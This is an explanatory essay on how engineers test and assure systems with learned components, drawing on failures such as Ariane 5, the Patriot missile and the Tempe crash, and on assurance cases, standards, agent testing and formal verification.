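| Case | Missing from the tests | Kind of gap | Check likely to have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium | Divisions that reach five table entries | Condition nobody listed | Comparing the table with its mathematical limits |
| Patriot | Fast targets after long running times | Condition nobody listed, then one that officials underestimated | An endurance test, or arithmetic on the Israeli data |
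| Ariane 5 | The rocket's own trajectory | Condition listed and left out | A ground test with simulated flight signals |
| 737 MAX | The sensor fault with all its warnings | Wrong assumption about pilots | A full simulation with ordinary airline crews |
| Volkswagen | Driving unlike the official schedule | Test the product could detect | Measurements on the road |
| Tempe | People crossing away from crosswalks, with no operator to help | Condition known and left out, and a wrong assumption about the operator | A dummy crossing in front of the car |

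The Pentium's fault is the only one that a longer run of random tests would clearly have found. In the other test programmes, the condition that triggered the failure had little or no chance of occurring. Ariane 5's simulated flights, for example, used a model in place of the real inertial reference unit, so ten thousand more of them would not have revealed the fault.

In many of these cases, somebody already had the missing information. Ariane 5's engineers knew its trajectory, the Army had the Israeli measurements, a Boeing pilot had struggled in the simulator, and Uber's trainers were preparing operators for jaywalkers. Volkswagen's engineers knew because they had written the software. The Pentium is the exception, although the mathematics of the table was in published papers. A test team listing edge cases on its own would probably have missed several of these conditions, but other people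 in the same organizations could have supplied them.

### Hindsight and selection

An investigator knows which condition led to the failure and can work back to the test that would have included it, but the engineers had to choose among thousands of conditions without knowing which would matter. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who had been told how a historical episode ended judged that ending more likely than people who had not been told. Knowing how Ariane 5 failed likewise makes the missing test look obvious. The Inquiry Board notes that reviews in such a programme deal successfully with thousands of problems and potential failures, and that this kind of design error is not easy to detect.

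One partial protection against hindsight is to count only what somebody had written down or measured before the accident. By that standard, the criticism of the Patriot's managers is strong, because they had the figures for the 20-hour limit two weeks earlier. The criticism of Intel is weaker, because we can say that a four-hour random test would have worked only now that the error rate is known. If the rate had been one in 9 trillion, the same test would have taken about five months.

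Selection is harder to correct for. Investigators look into systems that failed visibly, usually after deaths or large losses. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists completed inquiries into crashes of developmental self-driving systems, so a car that behaved well would not normally appear there. The threshold for opening an investigation also varies. NTSB opened one after a Waymo car struck a student who reported only minor injuries, while faults in less conspicuous products may never be investigated. The six cases here are a further selection, and they are famous partly because their causes are easy to explain.

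These investigations can't provide a failure rate, because all six systems were included for having failed. Finding out how often leaving out a realistic trajectory leads to disaster would require counting the projects that left one out and suffered no harm, and few people write reports about those. Even a single product can have many faults that attract no inquiry. Intel's 1995 list for the Pentium contained 21 known errors, including the division fault.

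## What standards and practitioners ask for beyond test results

Investigators describe the gaps in a test programme after an accident. Engineers who build products with learned components can often describe such gaps beforehand, and researchers have asked thousands of them. Nahar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components*, pooled 50 papers that reported 947 interviews and 3,811 survey responses. (The total of 4,758 may count some people twice, and seven papers gave no numbers.)

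The most common complaint about testing was the lack of a specification, which came up in 19 papers. Practitioners accepted that no model would always be right, but they found it hard to decide how many and what kinds of mistakes to allow. In eight papers, they said that testing the whole system was difficult and often neglected. Some products failed even though the model had given the right answer, because the software around it handled errors badly. Nine papers reported that teams had no standard way to assess qualities such as safety, security and fairness. Some teams waited for customers to complain about unfair results.

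The number of papers that report a problem is only a rough guide to how common it is, since researchers studying fairness, for example, may never have asked about system tests. Nahar and colleagues were surprised that so few practitioners raised testing beyond the model. They suggest practitioners may not find it difficult, or that most organizations had not got far enough to think about it. All 50 papers date from 2022 or earlier, before most companies began building products on large language models.

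### What the National Academies committee found

The US National Academies' consensus report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) finds that current learned components "fall short of safety-critical standards" because training favours common conditions over rare ones. Developers usually train a model to minimize its average error. That average can fall when the model gets slightly better at common daylight scenes but much worse at rare night scenes.

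The committee therefore describes an approach in which engineers divide the operating domain into scenarios, such as a right turn across a crosswalk, and set an accuracy target for each based on how much harm an error could do. A bad result in one scenario would then show up even if the average was good. But this takes far more testing. If a limit of one miss in 1,000 applies separately to 100 scenarios, the 3/*p* rule requires 300,000 trials without a miss instead of 3,000.

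A list of scenarios also can't include objects that nobody has thought of. The committee wants each learned component to have a novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input is unlike the training data. These detectors can still miss new objects, because a network learns only the features it needed for its training task. If it learned to separate cars from bicycles by width alone, it will represent a horse-drawn cart in much the same way as a car, and the detector will raise no alarm.

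Testers can withhold some kinds of object from training and count how many of them the novelty detector catches. The result applies to future novelties only if they resemble the withheld objects, and the National Academies committee says nobody can check that before deployment. Software that checks whether a car is still inside its operating domain has a similar problem, since it may need a learned component to recognize fog. The committee proposes collecting data after release and retraining the system as new objects appear. Engineers would then have to test it again.

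### An assurance case for the pedestrian detector

In an assurance case, engineers write down why they think the evidence is sufficient. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides such a case into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the detector finds pedestrians in time". Evidence is an established fact, such as a test result. An argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim, and reviewers can dispute it even if they accept the evidence.

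The main claim for SMIRK, the simulated braking system, is that it brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues identified two hazards. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the result may be fatal, but the driver can still brake. If the car brakes for something that is not a pedestrian, that can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. The case therefore needs separate claims about misses and false alarms. A short version, assuming that the detector meets its limits, might look like this:

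| Claim | Test evidence | What the tests leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The detector finds pedestrians in time | It misses at most 7% of them within 50 metres | People unlike the figures in the simulator's catalogue |
| It does not keep missing the same pedestrian | In 99% of five-image sequences, it misses at most one image | Whether certain clothes or poses cause runs of misses |
| It rarely reports a pedestrian who isn't there | At most one false alarm per 1,000 images | Objects that the simulator does not contain |
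| Drivers use it only in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h | None | How often drivers go outside these limits |

The argument for the first claim is that the held-out figures resemble the people the car will meet. Someone who doubts this can reject the claim while accepting every test result. The third claim is probably the weakest of those with test evidence, because Borg and colleagues concluded that simulated data are especially limited as examples of non-pedestrians. The requirements also cover only upright pedestrians, so the case does not address people who have fallen in the road.

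The second claim needs its own evidence because a low miss rate does not imply it. If the detector had a 7 percent chance of missing the pedestrian in each image, independently of the others, it would miss two or more images in

$$1-0.93^5-5(0.07)(0.93^4)\approx 4.2\%$$

of five-image sequences, about four times the limit. Meeting the limit would take a miss rate of about 3.3 percent per image. If a particular coat causes the misses, they will come in runs, and even a rate of 3.3 percent could leave about 3.3 percent of sequences outside the limit.

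Most assurance cases describe the fourth kind of gap only in words. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) shows how to include it in the calculation. Its example is a stop-sign detector for German roads that may miss at most 0.2 percent of signs without giving a warning. To show with 99.99 percent confidence that the detector meets this limit, it must miss the sign in fewer than 149 of 100,000 test images.

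But the car may cross into France, or Germany may redesign its signs. Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the domain, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the detector fails every time it is outside. If that is the case for a share *o* of the signs it meets, the miss rate *m* inside the domain must satisfy

$$m(1-o)+o\le 0.002$$

They estimate *o* at 0.05 percent from data on where cars have been and how often signs change. This lowers the permitted miss rate from 0.2 to about 0.15 percent, and the permitted number of misses in the test to about 105. If *o* reached 0.2 percent, even a perfect test result would not support the claim. The estimate of *o* depends partly on expert judgement, so the total does too, even though it looks precise.

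### From York's guidance to cases for language models

SMIRK's developers followed AMLAS, the University of York's 2021 guidance, which has six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, developers produce part of the written argument as well as part of the product. They turn the hazards of the whole system into requirements that a model can meet. For example, "identify pedestrians in their correct position" becomes a rule that the box around a pedestrian may be at most 10 percent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person.

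The engineers who verify the model must be sufficiently independent of those who built it, and they keep a log showing that the developers never saw the test data. They should test at boundaries and in conditions known to cause trouble. If a network that predicts stopping distances gives safe answers at all but three of the tested combinations of temperature, humidity and rain, the engineers may need to run more tests around those three. After deployment, the system has to check the assumptions behind the safety case. For instance, a car whose detector works only in daylight would measure the light and return control to the driver at dusk. The Tempe crash showed that this arrangement also needs evidence that the driver will be paying attention.

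AMLAS covers only the learned component, and mainly models that developers train once on labelled data. York has since published SACE, which gives guidance for the whole system in its environment. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* describes SACE as sitting above AMLAS.

Language models fit this scheme less well. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover much of what such a model can do only after training it, so they can't list all the hazards at the start. If a company builds a product on another company's model, that model may also change without notice, making the product's assurance case out of date. Lee and colleagues offer templates for such situations, including one for updates, and illustrate their approach with a system that evaluates bids for government contracts.

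In their view, where nobody has an agreed set of right answers, the case often has to rest on showing that the new system is no riskier than the one it replaces. This is reasonable if someone has measured the old system's error rate. But few people have measured how often officials choose the wrong bid, and without that figure the comparison puts no limit on the new system's error rate. Claims that a model cannot do something harmful are also hard to support, because the evidence is usually that testers tried and failed to make it do so. The attacks on Go programs showed that the strength of such evidence depends on how hard the testers tried.

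*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, makes approval conditional on continued monitoring and repeated testing after release. It also warns about specialists who each check only their own part. For example, a security team may test a robot's software without altering its camera images, while a safety board approves its mechanical parts without considering what an altered image could make the robot do.

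### Agents that act over many steps

This problem is worse for agents, systems in which a language model plans, uses tools and stores information over many steps. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, argue that testing an agent's parts separately is not enough to assure the whole agent. If an agent makes a serious mistake in 1 percent of its steps, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing a 50-step task without one is 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or 60.5 percent. An agent may also correct some of its mistakes, or an early mistake may cause several more, and tests of single steps don't show either effect.

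An agent can also do harm without any part failing its own test. If it retrieves a customer's record with one tool and emails it to the wrong person with another, both tools have worked as specified. Mirto and colleagues therefore want testers to judge whole sequences of actions, in realistic and hostile conditions, and to keep monitoring after release. They also want developers to state the limits within which an agent may act on its own, since an instruction such as "act helpfully" gives testers no acceptance criterion.

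Engineers knew before there were agents that a system can fail even when each of its parts works, as Ariane 5 demonstrated. Mirto and colleagues accept that traditional tests remain necessary and that good practice already includes tests of the integrated system. The new difficulties are mostly the number of possible sequences and the way an agent's memory, tools and surroundings change during use. Researchers have given these changes little attention so far. Of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues classified, 105 were mainly about behaviour and only 14 about whether evidence stays valid over time. These counts do not measure the quality of the research.

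### What regulators require

The aviation software standard DO-178C requires every test to come from a requirement, a rule that is hard to apply to a detector whose requirements do not define a pedestrian. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a more general scheme, the Overarching Properties, which its supporters have proposed for future certification of civil aircraft in the United States. Developers would have to show that the specification captures what the system is for, that the implementation meets the specification, and that anything extra in the implementation does no unacceptable harm. All three are hard to show for a trained network, the third because the network may have learned unrequested behaviour that nobody has found.

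ISO 21448 is a standard for carmakers that covers hazards arising when nothing has broken, such as when a camera system works as designed but performs poorly in glare. Borg and colleagues explain that engineers first test the scenarios they know to be hazardous, then search for unknown ones and estimate how likely a car is to meet those that remain. If the remaining risk is too high, they must change the function. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, centres on a safety case and also requires measurements during use. For example, a maker might count how often its cars come within a metre of a pedestrian, to discover a problem before a collision occurs.

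The US road-safety regulator is also adding a simple test of outcomes. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, it has completed a rule that will make automatic emergency braking standard on passenger cars and light trucks by September 2029. The rule includes track tests with pedestrian dummies, by day and by night. These tests are easy to enforce, but a car can pass them and still fail to detect people in situations that the track does not reproduce.

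Rules for medical devices put more weight on what happens after approval. Mirto and colleagues report that EU law requires makers to monitor their devices in use and keep documentation, but the official guidance on applying this to AI is not binding. The US Food and Drug Administration has final guidance on plans in which a maker describes future changes to a model and how it will test them. The agency's guidance on managing AI software over its whole lifetime is still a draft.

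The EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to test them before sale against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the makers have set in advance. These thresholds work like acceptance criteria in ordinary engineering, but they allow for a component that is sometimes wrong. The Act does not specify the thresholds, so makers still have to justify the ones they choose. Its requirements take effect in stages, and cars and aircraft mostly remain under their own EU legislation.

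### Whether to trust the learned component

Bloomfield and Rushby would place as little trust as possible in the learned component and surround it with simpler systems that engineers understand. Other engineers try to justify trust in the component itself by training and testing it carefully and restricting what it may do. Bloomfield and Rushby regard these approaches as ends of a spectrum, and many designs combine them.

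Conventional safeguards around a learned component work well when engineers can define what is unsafe in terms that ordinary instruments measure. Engineers then don't need to predict what the component will do. An unmanned aircraft can use a learned controller for everything if a conventional navigation system checks that the aircraft stays inside a permitted block of airspace and conventional guidance takes over when it strays. Similarly, a software agent that must not delete customer records can run under an account that lacks permission to delete them.

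On a road, however, what is unsafe depends on what is nearby. A safeguard can use physics to check whether a planned manoeuvre would hit anything, but the check depends on object positions that usually come from a learned perception system. If that system misses a pedestrian, the safeguard will allow a manoeuvre that would hit them. This is the strongest objection to relying on safeguards, and Bloomfield and Rushby raise it themselves.

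A safeguard could brake for any solid object on a collision course, without having to recognise what the object is. SMIRK's radar could do this without the camera, but the car would then also brake hard for traffic cones, creating the hazard that its driver can do least about. Braking also doesn't prevent every kind of accident. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an American study that sorted 5.9 million crashes into 37 categories, only some of which are forward collisions. The main system also has to avoid even safe manoeuvres if they would set off the safeguard. A crude safeguard can still be worth having, since Volvo's emergency braking, which Uber had switched off, would probably have prevented the death in Tempe.

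The strongest objection to relying on a machine-learning component is that nobody can demonstrate the required failure rate. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) puts the target for safety-critical systems at about one failure in 100 million hours, which he thinks AI components alone cannot currently guarantee. Demonstrating this rate by testing would require running one copy for about 34,000 years without a failure. Conservative Bayesian inference could shorten the test only if there were strong grounds for confidence beforehand, which interpretability research might one day supply.

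The two objections apply more strongly in some cases than in others. Where a simple check can recognize the danger, there is little reason to rely on the component. For a pedestrian detector, engineers need a good component and a way to limit the harm its mistakes can cause, such as lowering the car's speed. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest changing the plan in some cases. A driverless shuttle with its own closed track, for example, may not need to recognize pedestrians.

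### Proof over a region of inputs

Developers can also try to prove something about a component. A test covers the inputs that somebody ran, but a proof can cover every input in a region. The usual property is local robustness. For a classifier *f*, an image *x*<sub>0</sub> and a small distance ε, it states that

$$\text{for every } x:\quad \max_i|x_i-x_{0,i}|\le\varepsilon\ \Rightarrow\ f(x)=f(x_0)$$

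where *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is the *i*-th number in the image. In words, no change of at most ε to each number can alter the label.

For a classifier that only compares a weighted sum of *n* numbers with a threshold, it takes one line to prove that small input changes cannot change the label. If each weight has size *w* and each number can change by at most ε, even an attacker can change the sum by at most ε*wn*, so the label cannot change when the sum starts further than that from the threshold.

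A deep network is harder to verify because it contains many units that switch on or off depending on the input. If 50 of them can switch within the region being checked, there are up to 2<sup>50</sup>, or about 10<sup>15</sup>, combinations to check. Verification programs rule out many combinations at once and split the rest into smaller cases, but computing time can grow exponentially with the number of splits. The National Academies committee judged that these methods were orders of magnitude short of handling networks the size of those used for perception, and not feasible for large language models. Its evidence came partly from a 2023 competition on small images, so the methods can probably handle larger networks now.

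Proofs would still need a specification even if computers were faster. If the detector misses a pedestrian in *x*<sub>0</sub>, a proof of local robustness shows that it also misses that pedestrian in every nearby image. The set of images the proof covers must also correspond to something in the world. AMLAS gives the example of a network that is provably stable when pixel values change by less than 0.06, from which a user can learn little about how it will perform in rain. Some researchers train a second network to imitate changes in the weather and then prove properties over its outputs, but these proofs apply to real weather only as far as the imitation is accurate.

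Proof is more useful when the inputs are a few physical quantities. Researchers have verified a small network that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. They proved that the regions where it gives alerts contain no inconsistent alerts. Engineers can describe those regions by distances, angles and speeds, so they know what the proof means for an aircraft.

Conventional software is even more suitable for verification, because some of its requirements are easy to state exactly. The work can still be slow. Engineers spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system.

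*Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) describes an outage on July 19, 2024, that shows the value of covering every input. The security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration file, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. It had validated the program in February and changed only the data in July. The file made the program read outside its permitted memory, so a proof that no file could cause this would have ruled out the crash. "Never read outside this memory" completely specifies that property, but nobody has a complete specification of "pedestrian" for a machine-learning component that has to recognize one.

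### What agreement can establish

When practitioners in many companies describe the same difficulty, their reports are good evidence that it is real but much weaker evidence for any particular remedy. Nahar and colleagues found far more agreement about the problems than about how to solve them. Shaw similarly complains that software engineering as a whole has many methods of assurance but no systematic understanding of their relative merits.

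Agreement among experts is also weaker evidence when they share the same training and have read the same papers. The National Academies committee suggests having several teams write a product's requirements separately, and treats close agreement as a sign that the requirements are valid. But programs written by separate teams in Knight and Leveson's experiment still failed on many of the same inputs. The partners in Ariane 5 all agreed to leave the rocket's trajectory out of a specification.

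A standard can make such an omission easier to see, because an auditor can check whether a maker listed its hazards, kept the test data separate and gave reasons for its limits. These checks don't measure how often the product fails. To find out how much AMLAS or ISO 21448 reduces failures, someone would have to compare failures in use between similar products whose makers did and did not follow it.
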